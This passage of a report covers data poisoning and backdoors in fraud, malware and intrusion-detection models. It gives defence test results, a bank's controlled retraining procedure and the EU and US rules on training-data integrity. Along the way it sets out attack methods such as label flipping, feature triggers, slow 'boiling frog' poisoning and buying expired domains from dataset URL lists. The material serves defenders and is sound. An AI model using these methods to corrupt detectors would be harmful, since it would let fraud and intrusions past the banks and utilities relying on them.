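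4. Find the paths that the suspicious group uses most, and cut the connections from the suspicious features into the network.

The researchers tested this on about 1.9 million records of simulated traffic at a small company, about 3% of them malicious. They put a trigger into 1% of the data, half in malicious records and half in legitimate ones, and changed the malicious records' labels to "legitimate". The first trigger was an unusual value of a single feature, the highest time-to-live (time-to-live is a counter that limits how far a packet can travel). The second combined unusual values of the highest and lowest time-to-live.

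| Trigger | Model | Malicious traffic caught without the trigger | Malicious traffic caught with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature | Before repair | 91.3% | 5.2% |
| One feature | After repair | 90.9% | 90.9% |
| Two features | Before repair | 90.9% | 0.0% |
| Two features | After repair | 90.9% | 90.5% |

The repair did not increase false positives on ordinary traffic and needed no further training. Unlike the repair by Spelter and colleagues, it also needed no data known to be clean.

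The triggers were easy to recognise, though. The highest time-to-live was between 62 and 64 in ordinary records and 66 in poisoned ones. In the first test, which used a single-feature trigger, almost every record with the trigger fell into one separate group. In the second, which used two features, 430 of the 3,573 records with the trigger fell into the main group, and the features stood out less than in the first test. Høyheim and colleagues suggest that triggers spread over several features might be harder to find, and the 2020 malware attack used up to 17.

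The test also assumes that the attacker can change labels, for example by publishing a poisoned dataset or bribing a labelling company. It is unknown whether the poisoned records in a clean-label attack would form a separate group.

The operator also needs data that contain the trigger, which someone who downloads a finished model may not have. The method works only for certain neural networks, so it does not apply to the decision-tree models that many malware and fraud detectors use. An analyst must still decide whether a suspicious feature is a backdoor or a harmless quirk of the data. Høyheim and colleagues planted the backdoors themselves, used one simulated dataset and did not compare the method with others. They also cite an argument that no method can guarantee that a model is free of backdoors.

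### Tracing the responsible records and repairing the model

Once an audit has found the responsible records, investigators can correct their labels or delete them, then retrain the model. Høyheim and colleagues note that correcting labels by hand takes time, that deletion can remove valuable data and that retraining a complex model may be too expensive.

A bank would usually do better to correct the labels. The 64 missed frauds would then become real examples of the attacker's methods, which should be at least as useful for training as the artificial frauds that Paladini and colleagues generated. Correcting labels doesn't help with clean-label poison in a malware set, because the labels are already right, so the vendor has to delete the files or remove the trigger from them.

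Finding the poisoned records can take many rounds of training. Suppose the data arrived in 1,000 batches and one of them caused the failure. Investigators could remove half of the batches, retrain, see whether the failure disappeared, and repeat the process with the half that contained the cause. They would identify the batch in about ten rounds. But if the attacker had spread the poison over many batches, either half might contain enough to keep the backdoor working after the other was removed.

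The search for poisoned files also has to be nearly complete. In the EMBER experiments, the best attack worked with a quarter of the 6,000 poisoned files, so a vendor that found 4,500 of them might retrain at great expense and still have a working backdoor.

Voting reduces the amount of retraining, because the operator can use the calculation that assigns records to parts to identify which models learned from them. If the suspicious records are in three of 50 parts, the operator has to retrain only three models, each on about 2% of the data. The advantage shrinks when the poisoned records are scattered. For example, 64 records assigned at random would reach about 36 of the 50 parts.

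Instead of retraining, an operator can block inputs that contain a known trigger, cut connections in the network or continue training on good data, but these alternatives have weaker results. A test with the trigger can confirm that the backdoor no longer works, but not that the poisoned records have stopped influencing other verdicts. Training a new model without those records removes their direct influence if investigators have found them all. Høyheim and colleagues also warn, citing work on language models, that editing a model's weights can substantially damage its performance on other inputs.

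Deleting records from storage does not change a model that has already learned from them. If a vendor updates its detector by fine-tuning, each version inherits what the previous one learned. To undo the poisoning, the vendor would have to return to a version from before the first poisoned record and repeat every later update without the poisoned records.

### Costs and attackers who know the defence

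Koh and colleagues argue that a defence tested only against basic attacks can give a false sense of security. By that standard, the perfect score of impact testing and the successful repairs of the intrusion detector are preliminary, because the attackers in both tests made no attempt to avoid the defence.

| Defence | Data needed | Attacks covered | Cost in false positives | Tested against an attacker who knew the defence? |
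|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact testing | Clean test examples that the attack would affect | Availability attacks | Rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages | No |
| Outlier removal | Enough normal records to define "unusual" | Poison that lies far from clean data | Discards clean records, 5% of each class in the test | Yes; it failed on text |
| Voting | Many examples of every class | Any attack, up to a fixed number of records | Less accurate models, so probably more false alarms | The guarantee holds for any attacker within the limit |
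| Active paths | Records that contain the trigger | Backdoors with changed labels | No increase on ordinary traffic | No |
| Traceback and repair | The stored training data and a known attack | Poison that investigators can find | Depends on how many clean records they delete | No |

The false positives may also affect some customers more than others. Someone who often travels or sends large sums abroad produces unusual but legitimate records. If a bank discards these as outliers, its model has less evidence that such payments are normal and may block more of them. The overall error rates that Koh and colleagues report would not show this difference, so a bank would have to measure false positives separately for customers whose records the filter often removes.

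## Governance of training data and retraining

Most technical defences need some data that the operator knows to be clean, and an audit after a breach needs a record of who supplied each example. Staff have to arrange both before an attack. They also have to decide who may change the training data and who may deploy a new model.

### The joint guidance of May 2025

*AI Data Security* (2025) is joint advice from the US National Security Agency (NSA), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and the national cyber security centres of Australia, New Zealand and the UK. It is mainly for organisations that use AI in their daily work, including operators of critical infrastructure. In its press release, the NSA (2025) encouraged organisations to adopt the recommended practices but did not require them to.

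The agencies cover three risks:

- The data supply chain. A company may train on data from someone else that was already corrupted when it arrived, or it may fail to protect the data afterwards.
- Maliciously modified data. This is data poisoning, although the agencies discuss honest errors and duplicates under the same heading.
- Data drift, which includes concept drift.

Five of the agencies' ten recommended practices directly concern the integrity of training data: recording its provenance, checking hashes, signing revisions, controlling access and processing data on trusted infrastructure. Another four mainly keep data confidential: encryption, certified storage devices, privacy techniques and secure deletion. The tenth is regular risk assessment.

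A hash is a short code calculated from a file or record. If anyone changes the data, the code no longer matches. A digital signature also ties the exact content to the holder of a secret key. The agencies want the original data signed, and they want anyone who later changes it to sign the new version. They recommend keeping these entries in an append-only ledger, where staff can add corrections but cannot overwrite earlier entries. Before each training run, the operator should check the database's certificate. If the check fails, it should stop the run and audit the whole database.

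Suppose a bank labels a transfer "genuine" by default in March and changes the label to "fraud" in April, after the customer complains. An append-only ledger keeps both labels, with their dates and the name of the employee who made the change. Investigators can then rebuild the training set as it stood on any day, which they need to do when they audit a missed fraud.

### What a signature proves

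Hashes work well against one cheap attack on public data. Some large datasets are lists of web addresses rather than copies of the content. When a domain on the list expires, anyone can buy it and replace the content. According to the NSA and its partners, an attacker can often control enough of the data to poison it effectively for about $1,000, and sometimes for as little as $60. If the publisher attaches a hash of the original content to each address, users can detect and discard replaced content when they download it.

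A hash cannot show that a transaction was labelled correctly. Suppose a fraudster sends 400 euros from a stolen account, and the bank records the amount, time and recipient correctly but labels the payment "genuine". The label is false, but the hash will still match, because it proves only that the record has not changed since the bank made it.

| Event | Would a hash or signature reveal it? | What the provenance record adds |
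|---|---|---|
| An intruder edits a stored record | Yes | When the last valid version existed |
| Someone swaps a supplier's file in transit | Yes, if the supplier signed the original | Who should have sent it |
| An employee changes labels and signs the changes | No | Which employee did it |
| A spammer reports spam as "not spam" | No | Which accounts made the reports |
| An attacker submits harmless files carrying a trigger | No | Which account submitted them, and when |
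| A bank misses a fraud and labels it "genuine" | No | That no person checked the label |

The agencies acknowledge that signed metadata cannot by itself establish whether content is true. They also advise operators to use only authoritative sources where possible. A bank's own ledger is a highly authoritative record of which payments took place, but it is also how missed fraud enters the training data.

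In its taxonomy of attacks, NIST describes cleaning the dataset first and then protecting its provenance and integrity. The order matters because signing an unchecked dataset also protects any poisoned data in it.

The agencies also suggest adding enough clean data to outnumber a small amount of poisoned data. They mention augmentation, which generates slightly altered copies of existing examples. This can work if the operator copies only examples known to be clean. Copying everything multiplies the poisoned examples too, so their share of the training set stays the same.

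### Gradual and abrupt change

The agencies advise operators to monitor a model's accuracy, inputs and outputs. They write that slow changes are more likely to come from drift, and that abrupt, dramatic changes are more likely to come from an attack, because attackers often want a quick and large effect.

This fits some availability attacks. At Microsoft in 2013, for example, false detections began a day after the altered files arrived. NIST also considers such attacks usually visible in standard performance metrics.

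The agencies' rule does not fit the "boiling frog" attack on the Abilene traffic detector, which worked even when traffic grew by only 5% a week. Someone applying the rule would probably have attributed the change to drift. The rule would also have missed the backdoors in the malware experiments, because they barely changed accuracy on ordinary files.

Abrupt changes often have innocent causes too. The agencies' examples of drift include a data field that switches from miles to kilometres and a merger that changes how employees use a network, either of which could happen overnight.

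Abrupt changes may still be more suspicious than gradual ones, as the rule assumes. Suppose an operator sees 100 harmless changes in a year, ten of them abrupt, and four attacks, two of them abrupt. Then two of the 12 abrupt changes (17%) are attacks, compared with two of the 92 gradual ones (2%). An operator with little time should look at the abrupt changes first. But most of them would be harmless, and an operator who dismissed the gradual ones would miss half of the attacks.

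Comparing each model with a fixed older version, as well as with last week's, makes slow poisoning easier to see. Traffic that grows by 5% a week looks almost unchanged from one week to the next, but after 13 weeks it is 89% higher. Genuine drift accumulates in the same way, so staff can use the comparison to decide where to look, but not to confirm poisoning.

They can then check where the change came from. A new shopping habit or a new version of a program tends to appear among many unrelated customers or suppliers. A change that comes from a few accounts and makes the model less likely to flag one valuable kind of transfer deserves investigation, even if it developed over months.

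### One controlled retraining

Corrupted records start to affect decisions when a model is retrained, so retraining is the best point for checks. NIST's (2026) outline of security measures for predictive AI, its term for models that forecast or classify, includes several relevant controls, such as change control and separate test environments. The outline and the joint guidance each cover parts of the procedure below, but neither assigns the decisions to particular jobs. The right-hand column therefore shows one workable arrangement for a bank.

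| Step | Decision | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Quarantine new data | When a record is ready for training | The manager responsible for fraud data |
| Cap each source | How much one customer, recipient or supplier may contribute | The security team |
| Audit labels | Whether a batch passes or needs more checks | The head of fraud investigations |
| Train a candidate | Which approved data and settings to use | The model's developers |
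| Compare it with the current model | Whether it is good enough to continue | A validation team independent of the developers |
| Run both in parallel | Whether the change in alerts is acceptable | The fraud operations manager |
| Approve | Whether the candidate goes into service | The model's owner, with a veto for the validation team |
| Sign | Whether the file is the one approved | The security team, which holds the key |
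| Roll back | Whether to withdraw the new model | The duty manager in fraud operations |

A hypothetical bank handles a million transfers a day, 1,000 of them fraudulent. Its current model catches 900 of the frauds, and the bank wants to train a new model.

**Quarantine** holds a bank's new transfers for, say, 30 days in a store that the training software cannot read, so that customers have time to notice missing money and complain. The NSA and its partners recommend a similar delay for Wikipedia, which publishes snapshots of its pages at known times. Attackers can make their edits just before a snapshot, and according to an analysis the agencies cite, they could poison as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. A longer gap between edit and snapshot gives reviewers time to reverse the edits.

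The bank can add frauds that investigators have confirmed to the training data without waiting, because the doubtful records are those labelled "genuine" by default. But if it adds this week's frauds without any equally recent legitimate transfers, the model may learn to treat anything new, such as the latest version of the banking app, as suspicious. Investigators should therefore also check some recent legitimate transfers and release them for training.

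Capping the number of training samples accepted from each source forces an attacker to control more sources. In the EMBER malware experiments, the attacker supplied 6,000 poisoned files, which would have required 60 accounts under a cap of 100 files per submitter. A cap makes the attack more expensive but does not prevent it, because criminals can buy accounts.

A cap on each customer's transfers would help the bank little. In one test in the Italian simulation, about 64 missed frauds from up to 30 accounts were enough for the attack to work. That is roughly two per account, and no sensible cap is that low. A cap on transfers to each recipient might help more if the stolen money went to a few accounts. Caps also need to apply within rare categories, where equal weighting failed to protect F-Secure's detector.

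The current model passes about 989,000 transfers a day, including 100 frauds. If investigators audited the labels by checking 1,000 of these transfers at random before any complaints arrived, they would have only about a 10% chance of finding a fraud. Suppose they could narrow the search to 20,000 transfers that contain 60 of the frauds, for example by looking at large payments to new recipients. The same 1,000 checks would then have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. Some checks should remain random, because an attacker may work out which transfers investigators prefer to examine, and because only a random sample gives an unbiased estimate of how many labels are wrong.

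**Training.** The developers train the candidate model in a separate environment, using only the approved and signed data. NIST suggests giving the training software, the live service and the monitoring tools separate identities, each with access only to the data it needs. An intruder who takes over the live service then cannot rewrite the training set. The developers should record the data, code and settings so that a colleague can repeat the run.

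**Comparison.** The validation team tests both models on a trusted test set with 1,000 verified frauds. Suppose the current model catches 900 and the candidate 880. The totals conceal some of the detail:

| | Candidate catches it | Candidate misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Current model catches it | 860 | 40 |
| Current model misses it | 20 | 80 |

If the two models were equally good, a split as uneven as 40 to 20 would occur by chance between 1% and 2% of the time. The team can also read through the 40 newly missed frauds. If they have little in common, the candidate may simply be worse. If most of them share a recipient country or an unusual combination of features, the team should look for recent training records with the same pattern.

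A separate collection of known attack cases should include frauds that earlier models missed and customers later reported. The bank can require an explanation for every case in it that the current model catches and the candidate misses, even if the candidate's overall score is better. Some of these misses will be acceptable, because a model that adapts to new fraud may stop detecting methods that criminals have abandoned. The developers should not have access to either collection, and the validation team has to add new cases regularly. Neither test will reveal a backdoor whose trigger is absent from the test data.

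**Parallel running.** The candidate model next scores live transfers for several days while the current model still makes the decisions. Staff can see immediately whether the number of alerts would double or whether one group of customers would have many more payments blocked. They can also examine transfers that the current model flags and the candidate would pass, since investigators already check some of those. Frauds that both models miss go undetected until customers complain, so a week without apparent problems is weak evidence that the candidate is safe.

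**Approval and signing.** Someone other than the developer who trained the model should approve it, so that one dishonest or compromised employee cannot put a corrupted model into service. The security team then signs the model file together with the hash of its training data and the test results. The live system should refuse any file without a valid signature.

**Rollback.** The bank keeps the previous model with the software that computes its features, because a model may fail if it receives features in a different format. Staff should rehearse the switch, and the duty manager should be able to order it without committee approval. Slow poisoning may also corrupt the previous version, so the bank needs several older copies too. Restoring an old model doesn't correct customers' histories, so staff also have to remove the missed frauds from the aggregated features.

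A malware vendor can follow much the same steps. Its sources are the accounts and companies that submit files, and its analysts can run a suspicious file again during quarantine. The label audit is harder for a network operator, because its staff may have to reconstruct what a machine was doing from its connection records.

### The cost of delay

Each check delays the model from learning about new fraud. Suppose criminals discover a method that produces 50 fraudulent transfers a day, worth 400 euros each. The current model misses all of them, and a retrained model would catch 80%. Every day of delay then costs 16,000 euros. A two-week procedure costs 224,000 euros, compared with 48,000 for a three-day one.

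The bank has to weigh this against the losses from poisoning that the checks prevent. If one update in 200 would otherwise contain poison that costs the bank two million euros, checks that always find it are worth an average of 10,000 euros per update. During the new fraud wave, this would justify a delay of about 15 hours. In a quiet week, waiting costs much less, so the checks can take longer. The one-in-200 probability is invented, and no bank has good data for estimating its own.

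The bank can avoid much of the conflict by responding to new fraud before it retrains. Analysts can write a fixed rule that blocks the new pattern within hours, while the training data stay in quarantine. Such rules will also block some legitimate payments, so each should have an expiry date.

An emergency procedure is also useful, but attackers may try to trigger it. A criminal who knows that the bank skips its checks in a crisis could start a conspicuous wave of fraud to get poisoned records into the next model. An emergency update should therefore shorten the parallel run but keep the caps and the comparison on known attack cases, both of which are quick.

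### Models trained by a vendor

A company that buys its detector cannot carry out the early steps, because the vendor holds the training data. The NSA and its partners advise buyers to consider requiring a formal certificate that a dataset or model is free from known compromised data. They would also like providers of large general-purpose models to explain how they filter training data and supply evidence, such as test results, that the filtering works.

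A vendor could truthfully certify that its training data contains no known poisoned examples without ever having looked for any. The buyer learns more by asking how the vendor searched, what it found and whether it tested the search by planting poisoned examples. A certificate also applies to only one version of the model, so it soon goes out of date if the vendor retrains weekly.

| Question for the vendor | What the buyer can verify |
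|---|---|
| Where do the training data come from, and how much comes from public feeds? | Little, without access to the data |
| How does the vendor limit each source and check labels? | An independent auditor's report, if the contract provides for one |
| Is this the model file that the vendor released? | The hash and signature |
| Does the update still detect what the previous version detected? | Results on the buyer's own verified cases |
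| Can the buyer postpone or reverse an update? | A rehearsal |
| When will the vendor report suspected poisoning? | The contract terms, but not whether the vendor will keep to them |

The buyer's own tests are the most dependable of these checks. In its outline, NIST assumes that the same quality metrics apply whether an organisation trains a model or buys it, and that nobody deploys a model that fails them. If a buyer tests an update on 300 randomly chosen known attacks and it misses none, the buyer can be 95% confident that it misses less than about 1% of attacks of that kind.

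Testing is harder when the model runs on the vendor's computers, because the buyer has no file to hash and the vendor may change the model between tests. The buyer can submit the same cases every day and look for changed verdicts, but the vendor might keep those cases and train on them, so they would no longer be an independent test. The contract should forbid this, and the buyer should hold some cases back.

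Postponing updates is risky here too, particularly for malware models, where each update may contain detections for malicious files already in circulation. A large company could install updates on a small group of computers first and on the rest a few hours later.

Contracts also need to settle who investigates incidents. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that participants at a NIST workshop on AI incidents asked for clear responsibilities between vendors and their partners and for access to useful evidence. NIST plans to produce guidance on incidents involving training and testing data, and to work on which provenance records organisations should keep for investigators.

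### Voluntary standards in late 2026

Several public bodies have been turning such practices into standards, but much of the work was unfinished in November 2026. The documents also differ in terminology because a US executive order of 29 September 2026 requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". NIST has renamed some of its projects as a result.

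NIST's taxonomy, AI 100-2, defines attacks and defences. Its current final edition dates from March 2025. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2026) published a draft of the next edition on 9 November, with comments due by 18 December. NIST (2026) described the draft as focused on agentic systems, which carry out tasks with some independence, so the 2025 edition remains the better reference for fraud, malware and intrusion models.

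The outline for predictive AI is part of a series of control overlays, each of which selects measures from SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security controls, and adapts them to a particular use. NIST published the outline in January 2026 and planned a full public draft by the third quarter of the US fiscal year (April to June). The January outline was still the latest version on the project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, when NIST updated the page on 20 October. NIST intends to finish the series in 2027.

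Its two worked examples are screening job applicants and predicting when machinery will need maintenance. Both models learn from the outcomes of earlier decisions, as a fraud model does. One control under consideration restricts inputs to trusted sources. A factory could apply this to its own sensors, but a bank's fraud model has to accept payments from everyone, including criminals. The bank would instead have to restrict which payments it trains on.

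NIST is also adapting its Cybersecurity Framework, a general guide to managing security risks, to cover AI. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) is a preliminary draft with three areas of focus: securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. A fraud or intrusion detector that uses AI falls under the first two, because it is used for defence and also needs to be secured. Comments closed in January 2026, and NIST held three working sessions in April and May. NIST had planned a fuller public draft for 2026, but the status on its project page, now titled *Cyber SI Profile*, is still "Reviewing Comments".

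The European work is further along. In April, ETSI (2025), the European telecommunications standards body, issued a technical specification with 13 principles for securing AI, divided into 72 more detailed principles. ETSI (2026) then announced a European standard based on it, EN 304 223, which lists data poisoning among the risks. According to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, the standard builds on the UK government's code of practice and on guidelines from the British and American cyber security agencies. The scope statement in ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) explicitly includes deep neural networks, so a bank that uses decision trees should check whether the standard covers its model before citing it in a contract.

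NIST's documents are voluntary. NIST tells organisations to adopt as many or as few of the overlays' suggestions as suit them. A buyer can make any of these documents binding on a vendor by writing it into the contract.

The joint guidance and NIST's outline recommend such practices without measuring how much they reduce poisoning. An operator could test them by running a drill on a copy of the training system. A small team would add marked records that imitate missed frauds or poisoned files, without telling the staff who run the checks, and then count how many each step stopped. The copy must stay separate from the live model, and the team must delete the marked records afterwards.

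## What laws and supervisors require

The joint guidance and NIST's documents are voluntary, but banks, network operators and security vendors also have legal duties. The EU's AI Act contains the most explicit duty concerning poisoning, but that duty does not apply to most fraud, malware and intrusion detectors, which fall mainly under general rules on operational resilience and cybersecurity.

### The poisoning duty in the AI Act

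Most of the AI Act's technical requirements apply only to systems it classifies as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires the security of these systems to include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect and respond to manipulation of the training data, tampering with pre-trained components, and evasion.

The European Union placed this duty on providers. A provider is a company that develops a system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A bank that builds a high-risk model for its own use is therefore a provider too.

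The words "where appropriate" in Article 15 are open to interpretation, so a company whose model learns only from its own sensors could reasonably do less than one whose model learns from data submitted by strangers. The article does not require any particular defence, and it sets no limit on how much damage a given poisoning rate may cause.

Article 15 also covers feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. If a high-risk system keeps learning after deployment, the provider must eliminate this risk or reduce it as far as possible. A bank that labels missed frauds as genuine transactions and then trains on them creates a similar loop, but its fraud model is usually not high-risk.

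### The exceptions for fraud and cybersecurity

Under the EU AI Act, a system can be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III, or because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, and meets certain safety conditions. Annex III includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, except those used to detect financial fraud. A model that only scores payments does not assess creditworthiness, so it would probably fall outside this entry even without the exception. Under Recital 58, fraud detection systems that EU law provides for in financial services should also not be considered high-risk.

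The fraud exception matters more when a lender combines fraud detection with credit scoring, for example in one model that estimates both whether applicants have lied about their income and whether they will repay a loan. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) considers it an open question how far the exception extends in the financial sector. A cautious lender would either separate the two tasks or treat the whole model as high-risk.

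Public authorities don't get the same exception. The European Commission considers a system high-risk if it flags applications for sickness benefits as possibly fraudulent, even when a person then decides whether the claim is false, because a flag can lead to delay, suspension or refusal. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give the contrasting example of a private accounting firm that looks for money laundering to meet its legal obligations. Its system does not fall under the high-risk entry for law enforcement because the firm acts on its own behalf.

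Annex III also covers safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Recital 55, quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, the Commission's draft guidelines keep this distinction. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives the control system for fire alarms in a cloud computing centre as an example of a high-risk system. A system used only to detect intruders on that centre's network would fall outside this part of Annex III.

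The word "solely" could matter at an industrial plant. The detectors that Kravchik and Shabtai tested learn from sensor readings, and a detector of this kind might catch a broken gauge as well as an attack. If a water company also relied on it to prevent a dangerous overflow, the detector would have a safety purpose, and the exclusion might not apply. Recital 55 mentions systems that monitor water pressure as possible safety components. Recitals help courts interpret a law but are not binding themselves.

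Ordinary malware scanners and spam filters need no exception, because no entry in Annex III covers them.

### Later dates and a narrower definition

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to those classified as high-risk because of product safety law.

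Systems already in use before the relevant date come under the Act only if their design later changes significantly, except that high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. It is unclear whether routine retraining counts as such a change. If it does not, a private lender could put a credit-scoring model into service in 2027 and keep training it on new data for years without coming under the Act's duty on data poisoning.

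The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a safety component. Under the new EU text, a safety function means preventing or reducing risks to the health and safety of people or property. A product that needs an outside assessment solely because of other risks no longer meets one of the conditions for high-risk status. Before the Omnibus, Digital Watch's *AI cybersecurity in devices deemed high-risk by European Commission* reported on a document in which the Commission expected AI cybersecurity components in internet-connected devices to be high-risk, based on the rules for radio equipment. The new text makes that interpretation harder to defend, although a component still counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety.

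### Should fraud and intrusion detectors be exempt?

One reason for the exceptions is that these systems protect the people whose data they process. Fraud and malware change quickly, so extra checks on each update could leave customers exposed for longer. Supervisors also already examine banks' computer systems, and a second set of rules would duplicate some of that work.

The main argument against the exceptions is that attackers routinely produce part of these detectors' training data. The duty to address data poisoning can apply to a system that ranks school applicants, which is less likely to learn from criminals, but not to a bank's fraud model. Detection mistakes can also harm people directly. A false positive can freeze an account just before the rent is due, and the Commission recognises this kind of harm when a public authority delays benefits. A missed intrusion at a water company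 could eventually cause physical damage.

These objections are a stronger argument for a duty to protect training data than for the full set of high-risk requirements. The Act classifies systems mainly by the harm they could do to people's safety and rights, not by how easily an attacker could corrupt them. Lawmakers could apply only the poisoning clause to fraud and intrusion detectors, so that quick security updates would not have to meet the other requirements.

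### Bank rules on model risk

For 15 years, the main US guidance on bank models was a Federal Reserve letter called SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, replaced both that letter and a 2021 statement on models used against money laundering. The Federal Reserve issued the new guidance jointly with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks.

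The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* covers statistical models and AI models that are neither generative nor agentic. It covers the usual fraud classifiers, but not simple fixed rules without a statistical basis. The agencies that issued it expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

Validation is normally done before a model's first use. It includes reviewing the design and the choice of data, and comparing the model's outputs with what happened. For a fraud model, the comparison should include late complaints and random checks, because missed frauds otherwise keep the default label "genuine".

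The guidance does not set a schedule for validating changes. How often and how thoroughly a bank validates a model depends partly on how often and how much the model changes. A bank that retrains daily could not repeat a full validation every time, so it would have to decide which changes need one, such as a new data source or an unusual shift in the model's decisions. If there is an urgent business need, a bank may use a model before validation is complete, with suitable controls such as limits on its use or closer monitoring. This could apply to an emergency update during a new wave of fraud.

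The same principles apply to models bought from vendors. The agencies acknowledge that a vendor may withhold its code, data or methods, but still consider it sound practice for the bank to understand the development data and monitor the model's results. A bank that cannot inspect the training data could meet part of this expectation by testing each version of the model on fraud cases the bank has verified.

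The guidance mentions data quality but not poisoning or deliberate manipulation, so a validation team could follow it carefully and still miss a backdoor. It also has little legal force. Supervisors will not criticize banks for failing to follow it, although they can still act against violations of law or unsafe practices that result from poor model risk management. The OCC's bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced plans to request information on banks' use of AI, so further changes are possible.

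Singapore's financial supervisor, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, has addressed AI more directly. It published a paper on banks' management of AI model risk in December 2024 and proposed guidelines for all financial institutions in November 2025. Under the proposal, firms would be expected to keep an inventory of their AI systems, assess how much each one matters, and apply controls on data, testing, outside suppliers, monitoring and changes throughout its life. A fraud model retrained every week would therefore need controls on both its new data and its new versions. The authority can consider how well a firm follows its guidelines when assessing the firm's risks, although the guidelines are not legally binding.

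### The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers financial firms' information and communication technology (ICT), has placed stronger duties on EU banks since January 2025. It applies whether or not an AI system is high-risk. Banks must protect their data from corruption and unauthorised access, and must record, test, assess and approve changes to their ICT systems. Deploying a retrained fraud model is such a change, so a bank should be able to show what it tested and who approved the new version.

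A bank that buys its model from a vendor remains fully responsible for complying with DORA. Its contract must require the vendor to help when an ICT incident affects the service. If the model supports a critical or important function, the contract must also give the bank rights to inspect and audit the vendor. These rights could help the bank find out where training data came from, although DORA does not specifically require vendors to disclose their training sets.

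Banks must report major ICT-related incidents to their national financial supervisor. The first report is due within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after the bank becomes aware of it. An intermediate report is due within 72 hours of the first, and a final report within a month of the intermediate one. Banks must also report major incidents that affect payment services or payment data, even if the cause lies outside their ICT systems.

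Much poisoning would probably not count as a major incident. The classification rules consider several effects, including the number of customers affected, the length of the disruption and the financial loss. Some simulated attacks on the Italian bank exceeded the €100,000 threshold for losses, but high losses alone do not make an incident major, and those attacks affected only 30 customers. A bank could therefore discover that missed frauds had influenced its model and have no duty to report it.

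### Network security rules and training data

NIS2 is an EU directive on cybersecurity that member states apply through national law. It covers medium-sized and large organisations, and some smaller ones, in sectors such as energy, transport, health and water. It also covers companies that manage security services for others. For banks, DORA's rules on managing risk and reporting incidents replace those in NIS2.

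The directive has no separate duty for AI training data, but its definition of a network and information system includes the digital data it stores and processes for its operation, use, protection and maintenance. Training data that a water company holds for its own intrusion detector fits this definition. The company must therefore control access to the data, manage the risks from its suppliers and build security into the development and maintenance of its systems. These duties are better suited to protecting against an intruder who edits the training data than against an attacker who influences it by sending traffic that the company records accurately.

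A company that only sells software may fall outside NIS2 but still come under the Cyber Resilience Act (European Union, 2024). This law requires manufacturers of products with digital elements to assess the cybersecurity risks of their products and handle vulnerabilities after sale. It puts intrusion detection systems in a category of important products that need an outside assessment. Under the original timetable, the reporting duties start on 11 September 2026 and most others on 11 December 2027.

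If an intrusion detector counts as high-risk under the AI Act, that law overlaps with the Cyber Resilience Act. The Omnibus allows a high-risk system that meets the relevant conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act to count as complying with the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act, so the vendor would not have to prove the same things twice.

### A bank's fraud model and a vendor's intrusion detector

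A fraud model that an EU bank trains for its own use is not high-risk under the AI Act. An intrusion detector that an EU vendor sells to a water company is not high-risk either, if it is used only for cybersecurity.

| | Bank | Vendor | Water company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main law | DORA | Cyber Resilience Act | NIS2, through national law |
| Duty to test | Must test its systems and changes to them | Must assess and test the security of its product | Must manage supplier risks and check that its security measures work |
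| What it must report | A major ICT or payment incident | A severe incident affecting the product's security, or a vulnerability that attackers are exploiting | A significant incident |
| To whom | National financial supervisor | National incident response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | National incident response team or other responsible authority |
| First deadline | 4 hours after classification as major, and at most 24 hours after discovery | 24 hours after discovery | 24 hours after discovery |

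None of these duties specifies a test for poisoning. The bank and the vendor must each decide whether their general duties require label audits or a search for backdoors. The water company depends largely on the vendor because it does not hold the original training data, but it can test each update on known attacks.

How the attacker corrupted the data can affect whether anyone must report it. If a bank employee secretly changed thousands of labels from "fraud" to "genuine", this would be an ICT-related incident, and the bank would have to judge whether it was major. The bank might also have to notify the data protection authority, since unlawful changes to personal data can count as a data breach. If criminals used stolen credentials to make a few transfers that the bank then mislabelled, the bank would probably treat each one as payment fraud. Staff might not recognise a security incident,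 because the bank's normal procedure would have produced the false labels.

Suppose an analyst at the vendor finds that an outsider used a public dataset to plant a backdoor in the detector. Because the backdoor could let an intruder past a product meant to protect customers' networks, there is good reason to treat it as a severe incident even before anyone uses it. The vendor would then have to report it and tell affected users. If the vendor also ran the detector for its customers, it could have a separate duty to report under NIS2.

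The water company must make its own report if the incident caused, or could cause, severe disruption, serious financial loss or considerable damage to others. It can report only if it knows about the backdoor, so its contract should require the vendor to warn it quickly.

The deadlines in all three cases start only after someone notices the incident, and DORA's shortest deadline starts when the bank classifies the incident as major. Many reports will remain confidential because the laws require companies to inform authorities and sometimes customers, but usually not the public.
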